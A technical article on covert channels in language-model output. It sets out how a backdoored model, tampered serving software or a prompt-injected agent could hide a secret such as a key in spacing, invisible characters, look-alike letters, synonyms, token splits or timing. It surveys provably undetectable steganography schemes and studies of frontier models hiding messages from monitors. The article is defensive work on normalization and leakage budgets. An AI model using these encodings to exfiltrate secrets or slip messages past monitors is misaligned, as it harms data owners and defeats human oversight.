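# Normalizing the Timing, Formatting and Wording of AI Output to Close Covert Channels

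## What a covert channel in model output is

A covert channel passes information through a feature of a message that was not designed to carry it. In a language model's output, that feature can be an invisible character, the spacing between sentences, the choice between two synonyms, or the time at which the answer arrives. Normalization defends against such channels. A component between the model and the recipient, called the normalizer, converts the different forms an answer could take into one standard form, which removes any information a sender had hidden in the original form.

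Suppose a company's assistant can read a 128-bit encryption key, which it needs for its work, and a customer asks it how often to water tomatoes. The answer is correct, but it has sixteen sentence breaks, some with one space and some with two. An accomplice who sees the answer reads one space as 0 and two as 1, and so gets sixteen bits of the key. Eight such answers reveal the whole key. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key finds nothing, because the key never appears as text.

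Access controls don't help either, since the assistant had permission to read the key and permission to answer. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this in its definition of a *covert channel*, which two cooperating entities use to violate a security policy without exceeding their access authorizations. In NIST's definition of a *side channel*, an attacker infers a secret by observing incidental features of a program, such as its execution time, without needing anyone inside to cooperate. The same feature can serve as either. For example, the size of encrypted packets is a side channel when it happens to reveal the topic of a conversation to an eavesdropper, and a covert channel when tampered software pads the packets to encode a key. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*,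 instead classifies channels by location, calling anything hidden in the content covert and anything in the timing, size or order of messages a side channel. Classifying them by cooperation is more useful to a defender, because a cooperating sender will look for another route when one closes.

### The confined program and the two prisoners

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who gives private data to a program (the service) owned by someone else. The customer can keep the service from accessing any other files, but it is much harder to stop it from passing the customer's data to the service's owner. Unlike with a wrong result, the customer generally sees no sign of such a leak. Lampson called the task of preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

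Two of his examples carry over to model output almost unchanged. The owner must get a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in it. Restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and Lampson thought that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The service can also vary the load it puts on the machine, which another program can observe. That channel is noisy, but a suitable code can get information through it as long as the load has any effect on the machine. (Lampson kept the name "covert channel" for the load and classed the bill as a legitimate channel. The tomato answer, with a key in its spacing, is closer to the bill.) His remedy was to let the customer determine everything that the service puts into such channels, with the operating system enforcing this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Enforcement might take a lot of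 resources, so for a customer willing to tolerate some leakage he proposed the less demanding option of limiting the channel's capacity.

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories gave the problem its best-known form in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells may exchange messages only through the warden's agents. The warden reads everything and passes only what looks innocuous, so to plan an escape the prisoners must hide a second message inside the permitted one. They also expect the warden to forge messages, so each message carries extra bits that prove who wrote it, and they can use some of these bits for the hidden message. Simmons later summarized the result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If a channel carries m bits of open message and r bits of authentication, the prisoners can send l hidden bits, with l smaller than r, by accepting only r − l bits of authentication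 and leaving the open message unchanged.

Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, a paper on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones, distinguishes a passive warden, who watches prisoners' messages and raises an alarm, from an active warden, who alters them. American postal censors in the Second World War acted as active wardens when they deleted the X's at the foot of love letters, shifted the hands of watches in the mail and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply came back: "is father dead or deceased?" The change destroyed any code that depended on the choice of word, but it also disrupted the correspondence. According to Anderson, an active warden can block hidden messages completely when the warden's model of the communication is at least as good as the prisoners' and the hidden information can be cleanly separated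 from the cover message. Spacing in prose nearly meets the second condition, but word choice often does not, so a warden who rewords text may only manage to slow the prisoners down.

A passive warden, or auditor, classically looks for hidden content by comparing a suspicious message with a stock of innocent ones. No such stock exists for a language model's written reasoning, since collecting it would require already knowing which texts are innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines hidden content by its use. A text hides something if it helps the receiver with some task more than it helps an equally capable reader who lacks the code. An active warden can aim to remove that advantage without deciding which messages hide something. After normalization, the receiver should do no better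 than the other reader.

### Who sends, and from where

In the threat model, a sender has a secret and some influence over the output, and a receiver can see the output after it leaves. The two have already agreed, by some other route, on a codebook that maps choices to bits. A normalizer sits between them. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tests a version in which the defender sees only the prompt and the candidate response, without the hidden message or a clean copy of the answer for comparison. Metere's attacker knows that the defence exists and picks an encoding to evade it, but cannot change its code or configuration. That last assumption matters most, because a sender who could reconfigure the normalizer would not need to evade it.

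"Sender" covers three quite different things, and they do not all have the same carriers (the features that hold the hidden bits) within reach.

The sender may be the model itself, if someone has trained the encoding into its weights. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) considers an institution that runs a model on an isolated network and uses it to write public communications. An attacker has fine-tuned the model to encode secrets from its prompt into fluent text, which the institution then publishes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a working attack of this kind, TrojanStego, in which fine-tuned models sent 32-bit secrets through ordinary prose. Accuracy was 87% on prompts held out of the training, and above 97% when the receiver took a majority vote over three answers. Such a model can hide secrets in anything its tokens (the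 word fragments it writes) can express, including the facts it mentions, its wording and its layout. It can influence timing only indirectly, for instance by writing more, because software outside the model controls when the text is sent.

Tampered serving software, the programs that run the model and deliver its answers, can do more. Dimgba and Williams describe an interceptor that captures the output and holds its own copy of the model, and a compromised decoder, the component that picks each token. Their options depend on their access. Hiding bits in the choice among the model's most likely next tokens requires the model's internal probabilities. Swapping synonyms requires only the finished text, the model's tokenizer and a codebook, and inserting invisible characters requires even less. The software can also delay a packet by a few milliseconds, so it has the finest timing control of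 the three.

The third sender is an honest model that follows instructions planted by an attacker. The attacker puts them in a web page or an email, and an agent (a model that acts through tools) reads them and carries them out. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that most observed malicious actions by agents need no poisoned weights. Metere assumes that this attacker controls what the agent tries to send and when, so every kind of carrier is open in principle, although the attacker can time only whole messages, not single tokens. The practical limit is the model's skill, since it has to carry out the encoding from a description. This limit is weaker than it looks, because Dimgba and Williams point to work in which agents with access to tools constructed sophisticated hiding schemes. If the codebook arrived in the injected text, a log of what the agent read will contain it, which gives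 the defender an advantage because nobody can simply read a codebook off a model's weights.

The differences between the three cases matter less to a defender than to an investigator, because a normalizer acts on the output no matter who shaped it. However, the normalizer must be the last software to process the output. It cannot defend against tampered software that runs after it or controls the machine it runs on, and Metere acknowledges this limit in his own design.

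### Counting hidden bits

Lampson's cheaper remedy, a bound on capacity, needs a unit. Shannon supplied it in 1948. In Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the uncertainty of a choice among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has zero. For a given number of options, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. Sixteen sentence breaks, each with one or two spaces, allow 2¹⁶ layouts, so they can carry at most sixteen bits.

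Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty the receiver gets rid of. Let the sender toss a fair coin, X, and write one space for heads and two for tails, and let Y be what the receiver sees:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the receiver's uncertainty about the coin after looking at the spacing. If the spacing arrives intact, no uncertainty remains and one bit has passed. If a normalizer has turned every double space into a single one, the receiver can still guess "heads" and be right half the time, but has learned nothing, so the mutual information is zero. Shannon worked out an intermediate case, in which a channel carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and one in a hundred is received wrongly. It delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990 because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong.

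Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any use of the channel can achieve. Shannon proved that a sender with a good enough code can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired. Noise that leaves some capacity therefore slows a leak but doesn't stop it. If a defender flips one spacing in nine at random, each break can still carry about half a bit, and the 128-bit key takes roughly sixteen answers to send instead of eight. Metere measures the mutual information that survives for particular encoders, which doesn't establish the channel's capacity because a better encoder might get more through.

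### Four layers of freedom

An answer offers many choices at once, and a defender needs to know which of them hold the bits. Shannon required of any measure of uncertainty that it should not matter whether a choice happens in one step or in several. Take three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them directly, or first toss a fair coin between the first option and the other two, and then, half the time, settle between those two at odds of two to one. The entropy is 1.46 bits either way. This rule, the chain rule, splits the freedom in an answer into a sum:

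H(answer) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning) + H(formatting | wording) + H(timing | text)

The bar means "given", and each term measures only what can still vary once everything to its left is fixed. Meaning covers which facts and examples the answer states, and in what order. Wording is the choice among sentences that state the same thing. Formatting covers the characters, spacing and markup that can still vary once the words are fixed, and timing is the choice of when to release the finished text. No bit is counted twice. The length of a text, for instance, adds no bits because its words and formatting already determine it.

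Suppose the question about tomatoes has four equally good answers, each with 256 acceptable wordings, sixteen sentence breaks that can each be spaced in two ways, and two possible release times. These layers can carry 2, 8, 16 and 1 bits, for a total of 27. Standardizing the spacing reduces the total to 11 bits. Using one standard wording for each answer as well would reduce it to 3, and also fixing the release time would reduce it to 2. These figures are upper limits. A sender who also wants to avoid detection must keep to the patterns of ordinary output, and so can send fewer bits.

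Anderson gives a bound of the same form for a news agency, which has to report events more or less truthfully. The hidden capacity is at most H(E) − H(M), where E is the set of allowed encodings and M is the set of allowed texts. If M stands for the content, the difference is the freedom in how to express it. An assistant that may pick its own examples can also use the freedom in M to hide information.

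In these terms, a normalizer is a function that maps many possible outputs to one. Shannon noted that a receiver can undo a distortion if no two transmitted signals produce the same received signal. A normalizer must break that condition. A program that swapped single and double spaces would change the whole layout but remove no bits, because the receiver could swap them back. Turning both into a single space maps all 2¹⁶ layouts to one, so no receiver can tell which of them the sender wrote. The number of bits that remain per answer cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of different outputs still possible, counting differences in timing.

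Anderson describes the same operation as picking one representative from a class of messages that mean the same, and adds that if their meanings differ slightly, the choice discards information. This hardly ever matters when normalizing spaces. It can matter with words, as in the censor's telegram, and normalizing meaning would amount to giving every customer the same advice. Even that would not eliminate leakage entirely, since, as Metere points out, an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

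## Finding the channels that plain text leaves open

A defender first lists every feature of the output that could vary without anyone objecting, then converts the number of options for each into bits. For example, a fuller version of the tomato answer could contain 200 words, a heading, a bulleted list of tips, and a short record for the customer's gardening app with five fields (crop, amount, unit, interval and season). The heading, the list and a few bold phrases use Markdown, a notation that marks layout with ordinary characters.

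| Carrier | Freedom in the sample answer | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | one or none in each of 199 gaps between words | 199 |
| Look-alike letters | 70 o's, each Latin or Cyrillic | 70 |
| Spaces | 16 sentence breaks, each with one or two spaces | 16 |
| Line breaks | 4 paragraph breaks, each with one or two blank lines | 4 |
| Punctuation | 10 apostrophes, each straight or curly | 10 |
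| Markdown | 3 possible bullet marks for the list; 5 bold phrases and a heading, each with two notations | 7.6 |
| Field order | 5 fields in any order | 6.9 |
| Numbers | 6 numbers, each in digits or words | 6 |
| Spelling | British or American throughout | 1 |
| Synonyms | 20 words, each with one substitute | 20 |
| Sentence forms | 5 sentences, each active or passive | 5 |
| Length | any of 512 values | 9 |
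| Release time | any of 16 agreed moments | 4 |
| Sending at all | an answer or silence | 1 |

The formatting carriers, from invisible characters down to field order, matter least to the customer but hold 313 bits, almost ten times the 32 bits that numbers, spelling, synonyms and sentence forms hold together. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape and letters from different alphabets that look the same. In Metere's example "Please confirm your password", each of the three o's can be Latin or Cyrillic, so the sentence can hide three bits without looking any different. The invisible characters alone hold 199 bits, enough for the 128-bit key from the earlier example, and a sender can hide more by putting several into one gap.

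Links and identifiers need their own row when an answer contains them. In base64, a common way of writing binary data with 64 printable characters, each character holds at most 6 bits. A 22-character identifier in a link can therefore hold up to 132 bits, which is enough for the whole key.

Some of these counts depend on how odd the sender is willing to let an answer look. Ten apostrophes hold ten bits only if the answer may mix straight and curly ones. Few writers do that, so a cautious sender keeps to one style and gets one bit, as with spelling. Field order is less conspicuous, because programs that read such records usually ignore it, and its capacity grows faster than the number of fields. Five fields hold log₂(5!) ≈ 6.9 bits, and ten hold 21.8. A text with n two-way synonym slots holds n bits, provided each word can change without forcing a change in another. Some texts have very few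 slots. Of 160 answers that Dimgba and Williams generated, only 104 could hold a test message in each of their three channels, and some had no word that the synonym codebook could swap.

The nine bits for length matter only when an eavesdropper sees the size of an encrypted message but cannot read it. Release time carries four bits if the receiver can distinguish sixteen moments, and it would carry more if the receiver had a better clock.

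A list of named carriers is bound to miss some. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, told three models to hide short phrases in ordinary answers. One rule was to write each letter as eight binary digits, but it didn't specify how the digits should appear in the text. In 706 of 7,200 answers, the researchers could read the phrase from patterns that weren't in any of the rules, such as odd and even word lengths standing for 1 and 0. They discovered some of these patterns only by examining the output. They also searched 1,500 of the texts for phrases that the models had not been told to hide, and found none. A defender who normalized synonyms and spacing but never thought of word lengths would leave that channel open.

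### What the choice of tokens can hold

Counting by token avoids that gap. A model draws each token from a probability distribution, and the entropy of that distribution is the most information a sender can put into the choice without changing the probabilities. The sum of these entropies over an answer covers its facts, wording and layout, along with any pattern in them. The total does not belong in the table as another row, because it measures much of the same freedom as the existing rows. It includes very little of the freedom to swap in Cyrillic letters, since a model left to itself would almost never scatter them through an English sentence.

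Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels*, had a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write 2,200 responses to one prompt asking for a humorous story in the style of Shakespeare. They recorded the probabilities behind about a million tokens and found an average entropy of 1.15 bits per token. About 40% of the tokens had zero entropy, because the settings left the model only one option, and the rest averaged 1.93 bits. The tomato answer is roughly 260 tokens long, so at the same average it could carry about 300 bits.

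Other models and settings give different figures. In *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, Jiang (2026) used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained only to continue text, and let them choose from their full vocabularies. A practical hiding scheme carried 2.67 bits per token in English, 3.57 in Chinese and 3.59 in Japanese. Gaure and colleagues had excluded the least likely tokens, roughly the last 5% of the probability, which lowers the entropy. Their lower figure is probably the better guide for an assistant answering a factual question, though a defender should measure the model in use.

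A text can hide another text of equal length. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025), Norelli and Bronstein generate the cover text directly from the secret instead of editing an existing text. Their method matches token ranks, so if a token of the secret was the model's third most likely choice in its place, the cover text also uses the third most likely choice in the corresponding place. Ordinary prose consists mostly of likely tokens, so the cover text does too, and it reads fluently.

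### One text, several token sequences

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words and their parts both have tokens, so the same word can be split in more than one way. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of "nobody", which a model can write as one token or as "no" followed by "body". *Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms* (Bauer, Howes and colleagues, 2021) describes a receiver who has to work out whether the first token of "these" was "t", "th", "the" or "these". A vocabulary can also contain two tokens with the same spelling, which no one can tell apart from the text alone.

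A person reading the answer, or a program that receives only its text, gets the same letters in every case. The programs that run the model can detect the difference, as can a second model that takes the tokens as direct input and anyone with access to a log of token numbers or an interface that returns them. Suppose that 100 words of the tomato answer each have a one-token and a two-token form. Someone with the token log could then read 100 bits that are not in the text. A customer who pays by the token could learn at most 6.7 bits from the bill, much as in Lampson's 1973 example, because there are only 101 possible token counts.

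The remedy is to pass on only the text, have the next program retokenize it in the standard way, and base any bill on that token count. Nonstandard splits are rare in honest output anyway. In Jiang's samples, at most 11 tokens in 1,000 differed from the standard tokenization.

The same ambiguity can make a receiver who sees only text lose a hidden message. If the model writes "week" and "end" as separate tokens, the receiver reads "weekend", reconstructs the wrong tokens and loses the message. Jiang reports that earlier work with 7-billion-parameter models lost 5–10% of 128-bit messages this way. An earlier remedy, SyncPool, groups tokens that begin alike and hides bits only in the choice of group. It works without errors, but many English tokens begin with a space, so they form one huge group with the bare space. With a full vocabulary, this leaves only 14% of the entropy usable.

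Jiang proved how much of this loss is unavoidable for any scheme that never fails, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and has a receiver who follows a single token sequence. Such a scheme can't carry message bits in the choice between a token and a longer one that begins with it, such as "week" and "weekend". These choices made up 7.2–9.0% of the entropy in the three languages. Jiang's own scheme settles them in advance with a shared secret key and uses the remaining entropy for the message. It recovered every message that the sender finished writing, so a defender can't count on tokenization errors to break the channel.

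### Hiding bits without changing the odds

A sender usually wants to go unnoticed as well. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a statistical test. An observer sees a text and must decide whether it came from the distribution of innocent texts, P_C, or from the distribution of texts with hidden messages, P_S. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two are:

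D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over all possible texts x. A system is ε-secure if this quantity is below ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, because the two distributions are then identical and even an observer with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess. In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proposed a less strict definition, which allows the distributions to differ as long as no observer with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of noticing. They proved that such systems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption.

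Language models make these definitions practical because they compute the probability of every possible next token. Software normally uses a random number to pick the token. A sender can instead use the bits of an encrypted message, which look random. Suppose the next word is "water" with probability 1/2, "soak" with 1/4 and "mist" with 1/4. The bit 0 selects "water", the bits 10 select "soak" and the bits 11 select "mist". Each word still appears exactly as often as it would with ordinary sampling. The receiver, who has the same model, prompt and key, recomputes the probabilities and reads the bits from the word. In this example, a word carries 1.5 bits on average, which is the entropy of the choice.

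Real probabilities seldom divide so neatly, and the published schemes differ mainly in how they handle the remainder. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes Meteor, by Kaptchuk and colleagues, as the first practical scheme for language models with a security proof. Meteor divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and reads the encrypted message as a binary fraction. The segment that contains the fraction determines the token. The receiver learns only the leading digits that all fractions in the segment share. A segment from 0.5 to 0.75 yields two bits, whereas one from 0.4 to 0.6 yields none, since some fractions in it begin with 0 and others with 1. Meteor then scrambles the message bits afresh for the next token, so any information left over from the segment is wasted. This matters most when one token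 has nearly all the probability. Bauer and colleagues report that Meteor's texts are 50% longer than those of arithmetic coding, a related method that follows the model's probabilities slightly less closely.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found the general form of a perfectly secure scheme. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates their two theorems. One is that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, which is a joint distribution of message M and text S that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. The other identifies the coupling that transmits most. The information transmitted is

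I(M;S) = H(M) + H(S) − H(M,S)

and since the coupling can't alter the first two terms, the best scheme is the one with the lowest joint entropy H(M,S). In the watering example, let the message be a single fair bit. Its entropy is 1, and the entropy of the word is 1.5. If the sender ignores the message and draws the word at random, the joint entropy is 2.5 and nothing gets through. If 0 always gives "water" and 1 gives "soak" or "mist" at random, the joint entropy falls to 1.5 and the whole bit gets through, with the same words in the same proportions.

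Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that the best known approximations come within one bit of it. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the iterative version Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built is slow for a full vocabulary and makes occasional bit errors. These limitations affect speed and reliability but don't make the message any easier to detect.

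Simpler schemes distort the token probabilities slightly, so it is possible to measure how much capacity they must give up to avoid detection. Gaure and colleagues split the candidate tokens into two sets of nearly equal probability, used a message bit to choose one, and repeated the process within the chosen set as long as the split was nearly even. Their detector had access to the model and its settings, and compared how surprising the chosen tokens were with how surprising they would be expected to be under honest sampling. The results began to resemble honest sampling only below about 0.5 bits per token, and at 0.46 the match was still imperfect. Even at 0.5 bits per token, the 128-bit key needs only 256 tokens, about the length of the tomato answer.

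The receiver doesn't need the exact model. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Silva, Sala and Gabrys, 2024) tested a receiver that had only a compressed copy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The channel carried a quarter of a bit per token with almost no divergence from the normal odds, and half a bit with a divergence of 0.0006. A receiver with no model could still read a quarter of a bit per token, but the sender had to distort the odds far more. The error-correcting codes behind these figures spread each block over 324 responses, so these rates suit a patient sender with a lot of traffic.

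### What "undetectable" assumes

A security proof compares hidden messages with a particular kind of innocent text, for an observer with particular knowledge. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, a 2008 paper, showed that some assumption about the source of innocent text is unavoidable. In the schemes above, innocent text means the same model's output at the same settings. Bauer and colleagues consider this the wrong comparison for messages on a public platform, where text that matches GPT-2 perfectly can still stand out among posts by people. An assistant's ordinary answers do come from a model, so a sender who matches that model's output leaves the operator no such difference to detect.

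The proofs also assume that the observer can't replay the random draws. An operator who recorded the draws and could rerun the model exactly would notice that it should have produced a different token.

Working programs can also be easier to detect than their security proofs imply. Jiang cites work by Cao and colleagues that detects Meteor and arithmetic coding because computers round probabilities, which removes the least likely tokens. The length of the text may also be a clue, since all the schemes Jiang compared stop writing once the hidden message is complete. A careful sender can fix flaws like these, so they help detect only careless ones.

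Detection fails against a scheme without such flaws because answers with hidden messages have the same distribution as innocent ones. A detector that flags 5% of innocent answers will also flag 5% of those with hidden messages, and to catch 90% of the hidden messages it would have to flag 90% of all answers. A normalizer avoids this problem because it doesn't have to tell the two kinds of answer apart. If it always replaces "soak" and "mist" with "water", it removes the bits that choice could carry, whether or not anyone used them to hide a message.

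The proofs don't protect the sender against rewriting, because they concern an observer who only watches. Dimgba and Williams point out that resistance to rewriting requires separate evidence. Schemes that work token by token are especially fragile. The receiver recomputes the odds for each token from the text before it, so one replaced word can corrupt everything decoded after it.

Removing a covert channel can be more dependable than detecting it, even when detection is possible in principle. Dimgba and Williams prevented full recovery of 103 out of 104 messages hidden in synonyms when they rewrote every answer, but only one when they rewrote just the answers flagged by a detector set to keep false alarms rare. Removal affects only the choices that the normalizer standardizes, so bits hidden in the assistant's choice of advice would remain.

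### What models can hide on their own

Every scheme with a security proof described above needs software that controls how the model samples. A model that merely follows instructions has to encode the message in its own writing, and until recently models were poor at this. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues found that the models of the time could not hide even short messages from a monitor under standard conditions, but could succeed when they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on a code beforehand. In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025), Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues reported up to 65% accuracy and 24 bits of hidden information, mostly undetected.

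*NEST* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could hide sequences of numbers. The model hid eight single digits without error every time, which amounts to 26.6 bits if the digits are random. With four-digit numbers, it got 92% of the individual numbers right but only 54% of the complete sequences. No model in the study could use hidden working of this kind to solve a problem. Sending a stored secret is easier, and it is the task that matters to a defender worried about keys and customer records. GPT-5.2 refused the instruction but still produced partly valid encodings in 6 of 644 trials.

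Fine-tuning can teach models more ways to hide text. *StegoBench* (2026) covers 18 published methods, and fine-tuning taught models the ones that rely on local token choices, with the strongest evidence for word substitution. An attacker who can fine-tune a model should therefore expect it to be able to use the method in the synonym row of the table.

The most detailed measurements come from Tailor and colleagues. They gave each model a hidden phrase of up to four words, a rule and space to reason privately, and a second copy of the same model then tried to read the phrase. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 89% of 2,400 attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 59% and GPT-5.4 mini in 53%. These are small, fast models, so the strongest models from the same companies may well do better. Some of the rules are easy to spot because a model can follow them by pasting a base64 string into its answer.

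In a separate experiment, the same researchers had models send four bits by choosing between the words in four fixed synonym pairs, such as "likely" and "probably". Gemini delivered all four bits every time, Claude 99% of the time and GPT 76%. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, did so 7% of the time, about the same as guessing among sixteen messages.

Each model also acted as a monitor and rated answers for suspiciousness from 0 to 10, without knowing the code. Gemini's answers with messages hidden in synonyms looked less suspicious than its ordinary answers, averaging 0.47 against 2.47. The two groups responded to different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Hiding messages in word lengths was much clumsier. In the main experiment, a Gemini answer that held a message in odd and even word lengths looked more suspicious than an ordinary answer in 98% of comparisons. A monitor that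 reads the text can catch strained writing but not a message hidden in ordinary synonyms.

Tailor and colleagues also altered the hidden messages to see whether the receiver's output would change. When they replaced a whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. When they changed a single letter, it returned the original phrase in 44 of 58. For instance, it still answered "media molds us" after the phrase had become "meeia molds us". English phrases contain enough redundancy for a receiver to repair small errors. A random key has no such redundancy, so these recovery rates probably overstate how well the same models would transmit one, unless the sender adds an error-correcting code. A normalizer that disturbs only a few of the choices in an answer may leave the message readable, so standardizing every choice of a given kind is safer.

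## Setting a limit and measuring what gets through

The number of hidden bits a defender can tolerate depends on the secret. The most Roger and Greenblatt found getting through a paraphraser in 2023 was 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 85 kilobytes, or about seventy answers as long as the one about tomatoes. A one-bit secret, such as whether a company will accept a takeover bid, takes a third of a kilobyte and fits in a single answer.

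The limit for a key has to stay well below the key's full length, because a receiver can guess the missing bits. If 216 bits of a 256-bit key leak, about a trillion combinations remain, and a computer can try them all.

### Official thresholds

The best-known official limits appear in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense adopted as a standard in 1985. They applied to computers that held information at several levels of classification. On such a machine, a rogue program with access to secret files could use a shared resource to signal to a program without clearance. On Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, the sender could fill the system's table of files in use, and the receiver could check whether there was room for another. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, puts the capacity of this channel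 at about 48 bits per second. Another channel, based on whether a directory was empty, reached only half a bit per second.

The section of the Criteria on this subject, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, contains three thresholds:

| Rate of the channel | Treatment in the Criteria | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| above 100 bits per second | "high", and out of place in a secure system | under 3 seconds |
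| below 1 bit per second | acceptable in most environments | over 4 minutes |
| above 0.1 bits per second | the system should be able to audit its use, wherever possible | under 43 minutes |

The threshold of 100 bits per second was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and a machine that leaks secrets as fast as it normally displays text can hardly be called secure. Slow channels were tolerated because closing them often slows the system down for everyone. Gligor's guide turns the thresholds into a procedure. Developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they can, reduce those they can't to 1 bit per second or less, audit any that stay above 0.1, and ignore the rest.

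Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies the values of 0.1 and 1 bits per second, and he gives two examples in which they would be badly wrong. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. He considers a channel of 10,000 bits per second acceptable there, because in an hour it would leak 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and auditors would very probably notice such long use. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay valid for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bits per second a key leaks in under 11 minutes, so he suggests a limit of 0.002, one five-millionth of the rate in the first example, so that the session ends before the whole key leaks.

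The old thresholds are far too high for an assistant that guards a long-lived key. A channel that leaks a steady 0.1 bits per second leaks 8,640 bits a day, enough for 33 keys of 256 bits each.

### Short secrets and a budget per answer

Any limit on a rate is weak protection for a short secret. Capacity, the usual measure, is the rate a channel can sustain in the long run. Millen (1987) gave it theoretical support by showing that, under several formal models of secure computers, information flows exactly when the corresponding channel has non-zero capacity. But Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, constructed a channel with zero capacity that still leaks. Its first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second two, the third four, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero, yet the first four bits arrive without error after 15 ticks.

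Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies the length (n bits), transmission time and fidelity of a message that the defender is prepared to let through. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak compromises from those that only a sustained, high-rate leak compromises. An assistant with access to a key is of the first kind.

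A defender can turn such a criterion into a limit per answer. Suppose the company replaces its 256-bit key every day, accepts that 64 bits of it may leak, and lets a customer ask 1,000 questions a day. Each answer may then carry at most 0.064 bits. The choice between answering and staying silent can carry a whole bit, so a sender who used it freely would exceed the limit more than fifteen times over. The company would have to allow fewer questions, change the key more often, or investigate silences that have no obvious cause. An accomplice with ten accounts gets ten times as many answers, so the limit should cover all the answers one person could collect, just as Gligor adds up the rates of channels that run in parallel.

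### Two upper bounds

Let S be the secret and B everything the receiver sees after normalization. If the normalizer has N possible outputs for a given request, then

I(S;B) ≤ H(B) ≤ log₂ N

The information that gets through cannot exceed the entropy of the output, and that entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of outputs.

The limit log₂ N holds for every sender, including one who knows the normalizer in detail and does not mind being caught. If the normalizer always turns the same input into the same output, and the sender can produce an input for each of the N outputs, the limit is exact, because the sender can choose any of them. The same limit applies to a normalizer that adds randomness, but it may let less through. The count has to include silence, error messages and distinguishable release times, as well as any outputs that don't normally occur but that a sender could provoke.

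Metere uses this bound for images, where a sender can encode bits in overall brightness. Forcing every image to the same brightness would ruin the images, so his software moves each image's brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves at most 3 bits per image, or to one of two, which leaves at most 1. In his tests, a sender who hid one bit in each image succeeded with either setting. That is within the bound, but a sender could still leak a key over many images.

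For free prose, N is too large to be useful. An answer of 260 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry about 4,300 bits. The entropy H(B) is a more useful limit if the sender has to keep the output looking normal. A sender who must reproduce the honest distribution of answers exactly can send no more bits than its entropy, which was roughly 300 bits for the tomato answer.

The two limits can also diverge when N is small. Suppose a normalizer reduces all answers to a request to four standard replies, and an honest assistant gives the first 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The count allows 2 bits per answer, but the entropy is 0.24 bits. A defender can rely on the lower figure only if someone checks the proportions over time, and a sender who needs to leak only one thing once may not care what later checks show. The entropy also depends on the request,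 which the accomplice chooses if the accomplice is the customer. A budget should therefore assume a request that allows many different answers, such as one for a poem, rather than one that allows few, such as one for a boiling point.

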